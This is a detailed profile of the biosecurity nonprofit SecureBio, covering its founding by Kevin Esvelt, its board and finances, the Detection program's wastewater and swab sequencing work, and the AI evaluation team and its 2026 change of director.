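# SecureBio: its organization, leadership and key staff

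## SecureBio's founding, founder, executive director and board

SecureBio is a nonprofit research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that works to prevent and detect catastrophic pandemics, natural or engineered. It runs two programs. SecureBio Detection is building an early-warning system for new pathogens. It uses metagenomic sequencing, which means reading all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, instead of testing for known diseases. SecureBio AI tests AI models for abilities that could help someone cause biological harm, and develops safeguards. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded SecureBio, which has been a legal entity since 2022. Ben Mueller is its executive director.

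Many documents refer to Detection by its older name, the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO). The program started under that name in 2021, in Esvelt's research group at MIT, and kept it until March 2026. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter about global catastrophic biological risks, reported the change in June.

SecureBio is legally a single entity, SecureBio, Inc., a Delaware corporation with tax exemption as a public charity. Such charities file a Form 990 every year, a public tax return that lists their officers, directors, pay and finances, and several websites republish these returns. In its first return, available through Siviq and covering 21 June to 31 December 2022, SecureBio reported no parent, no subsidiary and no "disregarded entity", meaning a wholly owned company that the tax authority treats as part of its owner. Those answers are now old, but Cause IQ's *Securebio*,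 a profile with filings through 2023, also classes the organization as independent. In August 2026 SecureBio still described Detection and AI as teams within one organization, though with separate leadership and budgets.

### Sculpting Evolution and SecureDNA

People often confuse SecureBio with two other bodies with ties to Esvelt. One is Sculpting Evolution, his research group at the MIT Media Lab. It is part of the university, and much of its work has little to do with pandemics. Its most visible project, according to MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt Granted Tenure*, is Mice Against Ticks, an attempt to stop Lyme disease on Nantucket by engineering mice that are immune to it.

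*Kevin Esvelt*, a profile from the Geneva science and diplomacy foundation GESDA, credits Esvelt as a co-founder of two nonprofits, SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation. SecureDNA is a Swiss foundation that provides free software for screening DNA orders. Commercial suppliers make DNA to whatever sequence a customer specifies, so a customer could in principle order the pieces of a dangerous virus. The software checks each order against a database of hazards, and it works both in suppliers' ordering systems and on benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's own lab.

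SecureBio is easily confused with SecureDNA because it used to develop the screening software itself, and it listed the software among its projects on its 2022 and 2023 tax returns. According to the return on Intellispect, during 2023 the team released an alpha version, tested it with major manufacturers and worked with gene-synthesis companies in the United States and China. SecureBio also paid four software contractors about $797,000 that year, more than a quarter of its spending. Most of that money probably went to SecureDNA, the only project on the return whose main product was software. SecureBio has since spun the project out into a foundation that it describes as independent and politically neutral, which matters because the tool is meant for suppliers in rival countries.

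### Delay, Detect, Defend

SecureBio calls Delay, Detect, Defend its founding framework. Mueller and a colleague told SoGive, a British group that advises donors, that the framework was all that existed when Mueller joined, around the start of 2022 (*Call notes with SecureBio*, January 2024). Esvelt published it in 2022 as a white paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, subtitled "Preparing for a Future in which Thousands Can Release New Pandemics". Its premise is that biotechnology keeps getting cheaper and easier, so the number of people able to make and release a dangerous pathogen will grow quickly, and no single barrier will stop all of them.

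The three parts work as successive lines of defense, starting with delay. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic needs a blueprint, materials and know-how. SecureBio's *Securing the future against catastrophic pandemics* proposes making these harder to get by restricting the spread of dangerous genomes, screening DNA orders, and deterring people who might share new hazards. These measures can only delay an attack. SecureBio told SoGive that it expected people to find ways around screening eventually, but that screening was still worth having because it makes the attempt much harder.

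Detect is for attempts that succeed anyway. Tests for known diseases will miss a new pathogen, and hospitals will notice a pathogen too late if its incubation period is so long that it infects a large population before anyone falls ill. This is why there is interest in sequencing everything in a sample and looking for genetic material that grows exponentially from week to week, which is a sign of spread even if the pathogen hasn't been identified.

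"Defend" means blocking infection physically. SecureBio considers new vaccines and drugs too slow and too expensive to rely on against an unknown pathogen. It preferred protective equipment that would keep essential workers safe through a severe pandemic, and far-UVC, low-wavelength ultraviolet light that can neutralize airborne pathogens indoors.

In 2022 SecureBio had one project each for delay (SecureDNA), detection (the NAO) and defense (far-UVC). The far-UVC work ended first. SecureBio had held expert workshops on the safety of far-UVC light over twelve months, which led to a major paper in 2023. It also designed a clinical study but decided it lacked the resources to run it. It now says it has no active work on far-UVC or protective equipment. SecureDNA also moved to its own foundation, which left only the detection project from the original three.

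The AI program was the newest and started in response to demand from AI developers. It fits under Delay, though the white paper's title doesn't mention AI. Delay depends partly on know-how being scarce, and that scarcity would end if a chatbot could coach a novice through laboratory work.

That leaves governments and other organizations to provide the third line of defense, which includes masks, clean air and emergency measures. This is a gap in Esvelt's plan, because detection alone doesn't protect anyone. SecureBio similarly wrote in August 2026 that detection is worthwhile only if it comes fast enough to trigger an effective response.

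### Kevin Esvelt

Esvelt trained as a biochemist, earned his doctorate at Harvard, and became known for his work on gene drives when CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen spot, was new. A parent normally has a one-in-two chance of passing a given gene to each offspring. A CRISPR gene drive cuts the partner chromosome and is copied into the gap, so nearly all offspring inherit it, and a small release can spread a trait through a wild population. MIT's *Emerging Technologies* (2026), a faculty list, credits Esvelt as the first to identify this possibility, in 2013. He and his colleagues broke with scientific custom by publishing the idea and calling for safeguards before they built a gene drive.

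Esvelt favored secrecy about pandemic viruses, at least for the most dangerous details. He told the US Senate in 2022 that credibly identifying a pandemic virus would immediately spread agents "as lethal as nuclear devices". This position can be reconciled with his openness about the gene drive, because early disclosure gave other people time to object and prepare. Publishing the genome of a virus known to be capable of causing a pandemic also provides instructions for making it to anyone with the means to do so, a group Esvelt says is growing.

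He wrote the new corporation's founding plan and became a director in 2022. SoGive calls him the founder in its notes, while SecureBio and GESDA call him a co-founder. None of the returns lists him in a management post. They list him as working one hour a week in 2022 and half an hour a week in 2023 and 2024, all unpaid. He influenced the organization through the framework and through research and policy writing, including recommendations on AI and biosecurity that he and two co-authors prepared in 2024 for NIST, the US standards agency.

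Esvelt was a director for at least part of 2024, but how long he stayed on the board is unclear. SecureBio listed him as a director on its 2024 return, the latest in Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, a profile updated in September 2026. A Form 990 covers everyone who served at any time in the year, and this one includes Vaishnav Sunil, who was treasurer only from January to September. The return therefore does not establish that Esvelt was still a director in December 2024 or in 2026.

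He is an associate professor at MIT, where he has had tenure since 1 July 2026 and leads Sculpting Evolution. MIT's announcement of his tenure covers gene drives, his biosecurity research and the Nantucket mice at some length but does not mention SecureBio. "Co-founder" is the safest description of his current connection to SecureBio.

### Ben Mueller and the board

A US nonprofit has no owners, so founding one does not give anyone a permanent right to run it. Founders usually choose the first directors and set the purpose. Esvelt could take part in governing SecureBio because he had a seat on the board.

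The board as a whole holds legal authority. It appoints and can dismiss the executive director, approves the budget, and is responsible for ensuring that the charity keeps to its purpose and obeys the law. The executive director runs the organization day to day, which in practice means hiring, raising money and deciding who works on what. Mueller, for example, recalls meeting the biologist Seth Donoughe in February 2024 and concluding after a few meetings that he was the right person to lead the AI program. This account appears in a note published with Donoughe's 2026 farewell post, *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, which also introduces his successor.

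Mueller ran strategy and operations at a financial technology company before he joined SecureBio, some months before the corporation's first tax period began. He was chief operating officer on the 2022 return, which he signed in November 2023, and he still had that title when he spoke to SoGive on 30 January 2024. He is executive director on the 2023 return, but the tax authority received the two versions of that return in October and November 2024. SecureBio therefore probably gave his title as of the filing date, and he became executive director between the end of January and mid-November 2024. He has the same title on the 2024 return. He also took over as treasurer from Sunil in September 2024.

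The returns list him as working 27.5 hours a week in 2022, one hour in 2023 and 15 in 2024. These figures are a poor guide to how much he worked, since one hour a week seems too little for a chief operating officer. The returns report no pay for him until 2024, when he received about $53,000.

The board itself started small. SecureBio reported three voting members in 2022, and the 2023 return identifies them as Esvelt, Mueller and Sawyer Bernath, who has run the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups. Three more directors appear for the first time on the 2024 return:

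- Christine Parthemore, a security specialist who has led the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research institute
- Michael Specter, a longtime science writer at *The New Yorker*
- Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who now works in science communication

None of the three took pay, and neither did Esvelt or Bernath. William Bradshaw, a scientist in the detection program, was the corporation's secretary. The secretary is an officer who normally keeps the corporation's formal records, and the post alone carries no vote on the board.

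According to the 2022 return, SecureBio had no members or shareholders, and nobody outside the board could appoint a director or veto a board decision. Sitting directors therefore choose new ones, as is common among US charities. This meant neither MIT nor any donor had a formal say in who governed SecureBio, though a large donor may have informal influence.

SecureBio's returns from 2022 to 2024 list no one as chair, the director who leads the board's meetings and usually sets their agenda. Some nonprofits give that office to the executive director. This is legal and keeps decisions quick, but it puts one person in charge of the body that is supposed to judge that person's work and set their pay. To offset this, boards that combine the posts usually have the other directors meet without the executive director, or make one of them the lead on pay and performance. If Mueller does chair SecureBio's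 board, its several unpaid outsiders matter much more.

In 2022 SecureBio reported an independent audit, a committee to oversee it, a conflict-of-interest policy that it monitored regularly, and protection for whistleblowers. It had no formal process for setting its top executive's pay. This mattered little that year because it paid none of its officers or directors, but it would matter more now.

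### Staff and finances

Tiffany Tzeng, a former product manager at the furniture retailer Wayfair, joined around mid-2022 and was operations manager by January 2024. Cause IQ's personnel list, updated in March 2025, shows her in that role and Alvaro Morales as director of operations. The 2023 filings list her pay as about $116,000. The 2024 return does not list her, but she may still have worked there, since charities have to list only their officers, directors and better-paid employees.

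SecureBio had three employees in 2022 and eight in 2023. It also relied heavily on contractors, so both figures understate how many people worked there. Impala's *Securebio Inc*, a breakdown of the 2024 return, reports that 48% of spending went to fees for outside service providers and 32% to salaries and benefits. Salaries and benefits came to about $1.4 million, nearly double the total for the year before. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that the AI team tripled its headcount during 2025.

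Money has come in faster than SecureBio has spent it, as the figures from Grantable show. The first row covers only about six months.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.4 million | $0.2 million | $3.3 million |
| 2023 | $4.3 million | $2.9 million | $4.9 million |
| 2024 | $7.3 million | $4.3 million | $8.5 million |

At the end of 2023, about $1.1 million of SecureBio's $4.7 million in net assets was restricted by donors to particular uses or periods. In 2024, 93% of its revenue came from contributions, about 4% from fees for services and none from government grants. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has recommended $3.43 million for the NAO, $570,000 for a separate early-warning project and about $1.42 million over three years for research on the risks of biotechnology. Other donors include the Aphorism Foundation ($1.16 million)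 and Founders Pledge ($548,000).

These totals no longer reflect SecureBio's size. In August 2026 it announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, for Detection only, with most of the planned work due within a year. The grant is more than twice the whole organization's 2024 revenue and about four times its spending that year.

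## The pathogen detection program and the people who run it

SecureBio Detection is older than SecureBio, and it left MIT in stages, the last of them in November 2024.

### From MIT project to SecureBio Detection

Will Bradshaw, Mike McLaren and Anjali Gopal, three members of the team, set out the plan in April 2022 in *Announcing the Nucleic Acid Observatory project for early detection of catastrophic biothreats*. Outbreaks grow exponentially, so catching one a few doublings earlier makes it far cheaper to contain. The team planned to sequence wastewater from airports and other sites, and hoped to start field trials by that autumn. It was small but well funded, and was hiring. Gopal later began working on the risks of AI.

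Later in 2022, the NAO became a joint project of MIT and the newly founded SecureBio. When the last ties to MIT ended in November 2024, the laboratory moved to Tufts Launchpad Biolabs in Boston's Chinatown and outgrew the space in about a year and a half. SecureBio (2026) announced in March that from 1 April the team would have 7,500 square feet of its own laboratory space in Kendall Square, Cambridge, near its office.

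The program kept its old name for more than a year after the split. Jeff Kaufman, who leads the program, announced the new one on SecureBio's blog on 9 March 2026. He wrote that separate branding had made sense while the project spanned two organizations, but had since become confusing. A large fraction of his team's calls with new contacts included a question about how the NAO and SecureBio were related, and the separate website, logo and color scheme made the NAO look like an independent organization. The new name also matches "SecureBio AI". Kaufman said that the team and its work would stay the same, and that he was sad to retire the old name.

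### What the team does

*Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens* (2024), which Kaufman presented at a defense conference, describes the work from collecting a sample to raising an alarm. Field samplers and partner institutions collect nasal swabs and wastewater. Laboratory staff extract the DNA and RNA, enrich the sample for viruses and sequence it, producing billions of short stretches of genetic code called reads. Computational staff write the software that searches the reads for known pathogens, signs of genetic engineering and viruses that are becoming more common. Analysts investigate whatever the software flags. Since 2025 the program has also had a response lead, who works out how to confirm a finding and whom to warn, and a partnerships lead, who looks for contracts and new sources of samples.

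### Jeff Kaufman

Kaufman is a software engineer with a degree in computer science and linguistics. He spent most of the ten years before 2022 at Google, where he last worked on how advertisements load. He and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away half their income from 2009 to 2022, more than $2 million, according to *Jeff Kaufman* (2026), a video profile from the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways to do good. He considered working on pandemics in 2017 but concluded that a software engineer could do little. In 2022 a friend at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, persuaded him that this had changed.

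He wrote to Bradshaw in early April 2022 and also considered joining SecureDNA, according to the timeline in *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022). He started at the NAO on 13 June.

Kaufman at first co-led the program. He introduced himself as its co-lead at the defense conference in December 2024, and an April 2025 copy of his résumé gives his title as "Co-Lead (Near-Term Detection)". By October 2025 the program had a single director. In SecureBio's *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response*, a job advertisement that closed that month, the new hire would report to the "NAO Director", as would the laboratory head in another advertisement. The change probably came between April and October 2025, perhaps by late August, when SecureBio announced the hiring round.

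Neither advertisement names the director, but it was almost certainly Kaufman. He was Director of Detection by June 2026, when the video profile came out. In the video he says he leads the NAO and looks back on "the last three years", so he probably recorded it in 2025.

Before he joined, Kaufman asked in a comment on Bradshaw and colleagues' announcement how long the system would take to get from a sample to a result, and suggested that a day or less was probably important. In August 2026 he answered his own question, writing that the team expects to reach three days by mid-2027, which he considers close to the limit of current technology. Shipping takes about three-quarters of a day, preparing the sample half a day, sequencing a day and the analysis a few hours.

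He had also decided that getting the reporting time below a day mattered less than he once thought. For a pathogen that doubles every three days, a system that is twice as sensitive can report three days later and do about as well, because it can pick up the outbreak one doubling earlier. Once the easy improvements have run out, doubling the sensitivity roughly doubles the cost, so saving one doubling time is worth about as much as doubling the budget. In August 2026, SecureBio put its current reporting time at fourteen days. By Kaufman's reasoning, cutting that to three would be worth roughly a twelvefold gain in sensitivity against such a pathogen, while going from three days to two would be worth only about a quarter more sensitivity.

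### Will Bradshaw and Mike McLaren

*Consider funding the Nucleic Acid Observatory to detect* (2024), a fundraising appeal from that November, explained that the co-lead titles came from the NAO's division into two sections. Near-Term Detection built and ran a pilot early-warning system, and Robust Detection developed methods for threats that the pilot could not yet find. In late 2024, for example, the Robust team worked out how to detect when a known virus was becoming more common in wastewater. The Near-Term team then took over the method for everyday use, while the Robust team tried to detect such increases without a list of known viruses.

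Kaufman led the Near-Term side. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *SecureBio pathogen early warning project*, also lists him as the leader of the early-warning work. The other co-lead was probably Bradshaw or McLaren, the two who signed a November 2024 funding appeal with Kaufman. The split may have ended when the program got a single director. SecureBio now describes Detection's research under three headings: comparing ways to monitor disease, designing computational methods, and piloting early warning.

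Bradshaw has a doctorate in genetics and computational immunology from the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing in Cologne. He was a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab, according to *Dr William Bradshaw*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy profile, and in 2020 he directed a data-science contest on tracing engineered DNA to its makers. At the NAO he has mostly compared ways of sampling a population, including air, swabs and wastewater. He was still contributing to the program's research in October 2025, when he and five others wrote about their *Lancet Microbe* paper on how well wastewater sequencing detects viruses.

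McLaren has worked mainly on how much of a virus shows up in a sample when a given share of the population has it. In February 2026 he presented the team's comparison of city wastewater with airplane lavatory waste, done with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the company Ginkgo. Human viruses made up a much larger share of the airplane samples, which gives some support to the original idea of monitoring airports, though SecureBio calls the result preliminary. McLaren's and Bradshaw's titles since the reorganization are unclear.

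### Sampling and laboratory staff

The program collects both wastewater and swabs because they have opposite strengths. One wastewater sample can cover a whole city, but very little of the genetic material in it comes from viruses that infect people. Kaufman estimated in 2024 that if 1% of a city had caught COVID-19 in the past week, about one in ten million wastewater reads would come from the virus, compared with one in 5,000 reads from a pool of swabs from 200 people. But to collect swabs, someone has to stand in a busy public place and ask strangers for them.

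SecureBio does much of its wastewater work through CASPER, a coalition with nine outside partners, most of them university laboratories. Samples go either to SecureBio or to Marc Johnson's laboratory at the University of Missouri for sequencing, and SecureBio helps pay for the Missouri work with a grant from Coefficient Giving, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. The program therefore depends heavily on people SecureBio does not employ. In its fastest result up to March 2026, Johnson told a local public health partner about measles in a wastewater sample seven days after the sample was collected.

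The swab program, Zephyr, is in Boston and belongs to SecureBio alone. In November 2025 it had four field samplers, who worked most weekdays and collected several hundred swabs a week. By March 2026 it had collected more than 16,000 swabs. Alessandro Zulli joined over the winter to lead it. He has a doctorate from Yale and previously worked at Stanford as a senior research engineer for WastewaterSCAN, a program that tests wastewater for disease.

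SecureBio hired three other people for laboratory work that winter:

- Jake Lloyd, research associate, who had been a Zephyr field sampler for almost a year
- Jared Gurzenda, senior research associate, who had worked on sequencing and laboratory automation at Inari Agriculture
- Matt Benczkowski, associate scientist, who came from Tessera Therapeutics

Gurzenda's background fits the team's plan to automate parts of its sample processing, which would produce results faster and free scientists for research. The team was also close to choosing a metagenomics scientist in March. According to SecureBio's job advertisement, *Metagenomics Scientist*, the new hire would run the main sequencing process and mentor junior scientists.

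### Computation and modeling

The main method for finding engineered pathogens uses software to look for reads that cross a junction between a known virus's genome and new material. Someone who modifies a virus will probably start from a known one, and many changes leave such a junction. To test the software, collaborators in Missouri added particles of three engineered viruses to raw sewage, and it reached 79% to 89% of the best possible performance. SecureBio (2025) reported that by July 2025 the software had searched 892 billion pairs of reads and flagged 413. The team classed 43 of these as "benign positives", presumably real engineering from a harmless source. In one such case, it traced an engineered virus to vaccine development at one of its sampling sites.

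A flagged read is too short to show the rest of the genome. Assembling everything in the sample would take too much computing power at this scale, so the team developed a method called outward assembly. It starts from the suspicious stretch, searches billions of reads for related ones and joins only those. Evan Fields wrote both of SecureBio's 2025 posts about the method. His profile at MATS, a research mentoring program, lists him as a senior research scientist. He has a doctorate in operations research and used to run data science and engineering at Zoba, a startup that served shared-transport companies. Jo Faraguna, a former protein engineer at Ginkgo, joined over the winter of 2025–26 as a bioinformatics engineer to build and run the analysis software.

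Other researchers study how large a system would have to be and what it should sample. In 2024, Dan Rice and Kaufman presented a simulator that estimates how likely a given design is to flag a new pathogen before it infects a certain share of the population. Kaufman thought at the time that a system could detect a new pathogen before it infected one person in a thousand for about $10 million a year, more than twice what all of SecureBio spent in 2024. He stressed that this estimate was uncertain.

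The researchers' posts on SecureBio's blog up to early March 2026 are a guide to who worked on what, though not to job titles.

| Researcher | Subjects | Latest signed post |
|---|---|---|
| Simon Grimm | Sensitivity of wastewater and swab sequencing | December 2025 |
| Dan Rice | Outbreak simulation, wastewater sensitivity | October 2025 |
| Lennart Justen | Air, blood and discarded laboratory samples | September 2025 |
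| Katherine Stansifer | Laboratory methods for RNA viruses in wastewater | September 2025 |
| Evan Fields | Outward assembly | July 2025 |
| Harmon Bhasin | Blood | February 2025 |

Fields had signed no posts since July 2025, but that is weak evidence that he had left. MATS lists him at "SecureBio Detection", a name that did not exist until March 2026.

### The 2025 hiring round

Until 2025 the NAO focused on the technical problem of getting from a sample to a detection. New funding from Open Philanthropy let it work on the whole process of early warning, including what happens after a detection. In August 2025 it announced four openings: heads of partnerships, laboratory science and biosecurity response, and a genomic biosecurity scientist, a virology role that involved investigating flagged sequences and judging how dangerous they were.

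The response job was a new kind of role. The team could lose credibility with health officials if it raised a false alarm, but waiting for certainty could waste the time gained by early detection. SecureBio wanted someone to decide in advance how to act in different cases, arrange for outside experts to check worrying findings, and build relationships with agencies such as the CDC before an emergency. The head of laboratory science had a more conventional job, which SecureBio's *NAO Head of Laboratory Science* describes as initially half management and half hands-on research.

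On 12 November 2025 SecureBio announced on social media that new team members were leading response, laboratory work and partnerships, but the announcement did not name them. Siham Elhamoumi was head of partnerships by March 2026. Kelly Chafin may be the head of response. SecureBio mentioned her that same month without giving her title, but she had spoken about biodefense at events run by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Brown University, which would fit the role. It is less clear who became head of laboratory science, or whether anyone took the virology role.

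### Software hiring and headcount

The team next ran short of software engineers. Kaufman (2026), in *SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers*, explained that by June 2026 it was processing more than 50 billion pairs of reads a week and expected to more than double that within a year. It also wanted to cut the computing time from about twelve hours to two. He advertised for an engineer to speed up the analysis, at $165,000 to $190,000, and a senior engineer to run the cloud computing, at $195,000 to $220,000. Neither job required a background in biology. The senior engineer's minimum pay is higher than the $180,000 maximum that SecureBio had advertised for its head of laboratory science, probably because SecureBio has to compete with technology companies for software engineers.

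Nine people worked full-time on the NAO in November 2024. If nobody left, the three new heads and five winter hires would bring the total to seventeen by March 2026, not counting field samplers or unannounced hires.

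## The AI program and its change of director in 2026

SecureBio AI began because AI developers wanted to know what helpful and harmful things their models could do in biology. SecureBio formed a team before it had set aside any money for one.

### An improvised start

In January 2024 the AI work cost about $700,000 every six months. According to SoGive, this paid for a team lead, a policy scientist, a research assistant, outside contractors and a few others. At that rate, a year of the program would have cost nearly half of what the whole organization spent in 2023. SecureBio had one in-house software engineer. It relied on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, to run the computing infrastructure for its work on safeguards. SecureBio mostly contributed its knowledge of biological risk to that work.

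SecureBio was paying for this work from its general funds, which it expected to cover the work only until March or April. Mueller and Tzeng told SoGive that extra donations would do more good here than anywhere else in the organization. If the money ran short, they would slow the work from April. They thought they could restart it later because contractors did most of it. They also planned to try the next round without a policy scientist.

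SecureBio also argued that AI companies shouldn't just do this work themselves, because hiring an in-house safety team adds internal friction and the work may suffer. The organizations doing the most similar work were RAND, a large US policy research institute, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. SecureBio saw its specialty as threats that spread exponentially. It designed its tests with AI companies and other evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, and each company got a slightly different version. At the time, SecureBio didn't think AI could yet engineer drastically new threats.

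### Anjali Gopal and the first papers

Anjali Gopal, who had helped announce the NAO in 2022, was the most visible researcher in this early period. She has a doctorate in bioengineering from Berkeley. According to GCSP's *Ms Anjali Gopal*, she worked early in the COVID-19 pandemic on using ultraviolet light to decontaminate protective equipment for reuse.

SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists four publications from 2023 and 2024, and Gopal is an author of three. She led a 2023 paper on whether releasing the weights of future language models would give many people access to pandemic agents. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. She also contributed to WMDP, a 2024 benchmark for measuring and reducing models' hazardous knowledge, and to the recommendations on AI and biosecurity that Esvelt co-wrote for NIST. SecureBio said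 in those recommendations that it had expanded its technical team because of AI's rapid progress over the previous year.

Gopal may have been the team lead listed in the January 2024 budget, but her exact title and how long she stayed are uncertain. GCSP lists her as a research scientist at MIT, and SecureBio described Sculpting Evolution to NIST as its "affiliated" research group. The AI work therefore seems to have been based at both MIT and SecureBio at first, as the NAO was. By mid-2026 Gopal was not among the program's leaders.

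### Seth Donoughe

When Mueller met Seth Donoughe in February 2024, the program had perhaps two months of funding left. Donoughe was a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago who built tools and computational models to study how cells signal, form tissues and evolve. He has a doctorate in organismic and evolutionary biology from Harvard, according to MATS's *Seth Donoughe*, and spent 16 years as a research biologist.

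In his note on Donoughe's farewell post, Mueller recalled that the program needed careful measurement, new methods, and someone with the energy to rally people behind a discipline that barely existed. Donoughe was not a virologist, and Mueller did not choose him for his knowledge of pathogens. It isn't clear when Donoughe formally became director, but he had the title by December 2025.

The program came to rely less on contractors while he ran it. In their review of 2025, Mueller and Donoughe wrote that the team tripled that year and that the new hires broadened its expertise in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. They did not give the team's resulting size. A multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving let the team plan and hire further ahead than it could in early 2024. The team also built a large network of outside specialists who contribute to its tests.

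At first the team mostly measured what models could do. By 2025 it was also supplying developers with datasets and lists of dangerous topics so they could filter hazardous material out of their training data. It also studied how people get around models' safeguards.

### The evaluations and their authors

By mid-2026 the team had built these main evaluations:

- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of hard virology questions, for comparing models with human experts.
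- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test cover neighboring fields and are not public.
- World-Class Biology (WCB) covers niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Experts score under 15%.
- ABC-Bench is for AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. It covers technical work relevant to biosecurity, including laboratory automation.
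- ABLE measures how well agents use specialized biological AI tools. SecureBio keeps it for independent assessments instead of licensing it openly.
- ReproBAIT measures whether an agent can rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it.

Author lists are the best evidence of who did what. In biology, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work and the last author usually heads the group, and both conventions seem to hold here. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper about a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites the program's two best-known evaluations with their authors in order. On the VCT paper of April 2025, Jasper Götting is first, Jon Sanders third and Donoughe last. On *ABC-Bench*, published in June 2026, Andrew Liu is first, Samira Nedungadi second and Donoughe again last. Götting, Liu, Sanders and Nedungadi took over the program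 that summer.

Some authors came from outside the AI program. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, co-wrote the VCT, so the early partnership continued past the program's first year. Lennart Justen and Harmon Bhasin, who both wrote for the detection program's blog, each worked on one of the two papers.

PhD biologists averaged 24% on ABC-Bench, and leading models matched or beat them. A laboratory robot also successfully carried out an AI-written protocol. That success is stronger evidence than a good score on written questions, because the protocol had to work. The evidence still covers only separate steps, and Mueller and Donoughe called it an open question how far benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

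### Jasper Götting

Götting is a virologist who earned his doctorate at Hannover Medical School with work on the sequencing, evolution and transmission of DNA viruses. He then joined Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research projects, as a fellow on its biosecurity team. According to the Foresight Institute, which made him a fellow in 2025, he drew up research roadmaps there for far-UVC air disinfection and clinical metagenomic sequencing. He worked on these technologies, which serve two of the three parts of Delay, Detect, Defend, before he worked on AI.

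Götting came to SecureBio in the spring of 2024 to co-lead the VCT, which Mueller called the program's first breakthrough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the test. Götting later became Head of AI Research, but it is unclear exactly when. Donoughe wrote that Götting had led AI research since 2024, while the Foresight Institute's 2025 profile calls him a research scientist, so he may well have been doing the job before he had the title. Donoughe and Mueller both describe him as a close partner in all the group's technical and strategic decisions, so he knew the director's job well before he took it on.

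### The handover

Donoughe announced that he was stepping down in a post that was online by 10 July 2026. He had still signed as director on 17 February. Götting's MATS profile listed him as Head of AI Research in June and Head of AI in August, while SecureBio calls him Director of AI. The change of director therefore probably came in June or early July, although such profiles often lag behind events.

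Donoughe wrote that the decision to leave was his own and that he would happily have stayed, but he felt compelled to take on other work. He thought AI might soon disrupt how society functions, and that someone had to prepare for a wide range of outcomes and coordinate the people who would have to respond. He considered SecureBio AI "neither institutionally positioned nor resourced" to do this alone. He was moving to RAND to work on readiness and on closer ties among those people. He would remain at SecureBio as Senior Advisor on Research and Policy, and expected to keep contributing to its research on AI systems that surpass human experts.

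Mueller gave much the same explanation from the organization's side. He expected superhuman AI scientists soon and thought preparing for them would take many organizations. He said Donoughe had struggled with the decision and concluded that the team could carry on without him. Mueller thought the best proof of what Donoughe had built was that SecureBio could promote his successors from within.

Both accounts come from a farewell that SecureBio published, and neither writer was likely to air a disagreement there. But the terms of the departure fit what they wrote. Donoughe kept an advisory role, and his closest colleague took over. His new employer is one of the two organizations that SecureBio described in 2024 as doing similar work, but he did not go there to build a rival testing program.

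### The problems Donoughe passed on

He left his successor three problems, the first of which already affects the program. Its tests depend on human experts to write the questions and check the answers, which stops working once models know more than the experts. When SecureBio tested an OpenAI model that came out in limited release on 26 June 2026, the model beat every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model's score on WCB as 68%, about nine percentage points above its predecessor's. Even on a test that experts mostly fail, 68% leaves little room for higher scores.

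One option is to set tasks that people can't do but can check, such as predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. Donoughe thought biology well suited to this because living systems raise endless questions of this kind, and experiments can settle them. The approach fails for new ideas, judgments and theories, whose value may not be clear for years. He pointed out that the most important science also happens in these areas.

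Some biologists doubt that AI could ever reach this point, because much of an expert's skill is manual or intuitive and can't be written down. Donoughe treated this as an open question, but his team's findings had made him less confident in the objection. He said that scientists, when studied carefully, tended to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agreed with one another, and how hard their knowledge was to put into words, though he gave no figures. The last finding matters most for SecureBio because, if practical know-how is easier to write down than experts believe, its scarcity will delay an attacker less than Esvelt's plan assumes.

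The second problem is that scientists increasingly work with AI, so testing a model alone can give misleading results. Researchers usually address this with uplift studies, controlled experiments that compare people with and without AI help. SecureBio was running such research, and Donoughe considered it essential. But he expected these studies to overestimate performance in some ways and badly underestimate it in others. He also wanted researchers to watch how scientists use AI in their laboratories.

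Donoughe's last problem was how to make discovery safe. Scientists have traditionally learned from their mistakes and published everything, which works as long as society can absorb the harm from each mistake. Donoughe argued that it could not absorb the harm from an engineered pathogen worse than anything in nature. This is close to Esvelt's case for secrecy about pandemic viruses, but Donoughe was asking for a process that would still let AI help scientists make beneficial discoveries. He thought a good-enough process was needed very soon, even without full agreement.

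### The new leadership

Three senior leaders support Götting. Mueller named no new Head of AI Research, so SecureBio seems to have split that job in two.

Andrew Liu, a computational scientist, became Head of Applied Research. His work on tracing engineered DNA to its makers overlaps with Bradshaw's in the detection program, and his work on screening DNA orders with cryptographic protection is close to SecureDNA's. He also has the clearest record in testing agents, as first author of ABC-Bench.

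Jon Sanders, the Head of Foundational Research, is a biologist and engineer. Sanders began by building deep-ocean sampling equipment and sequencing microbes from exotic animals, and now applies that hardware experience to the program's laboratory work and its "superhuman science" projects. This work puts Sanders closest to the first of Donoughe's problems, and probably to the uplift studies.

Samira Nedungadi is Head of Engineering and runs the software and infrastructure behind the evaluations. Mueller wrote that the team could not do any of its evaluations or pre-release assessments without Nedungadi, whom he credited with making its systems professional. Engineering may be the part of the program that has changed most since the team had a single in-house engineer.

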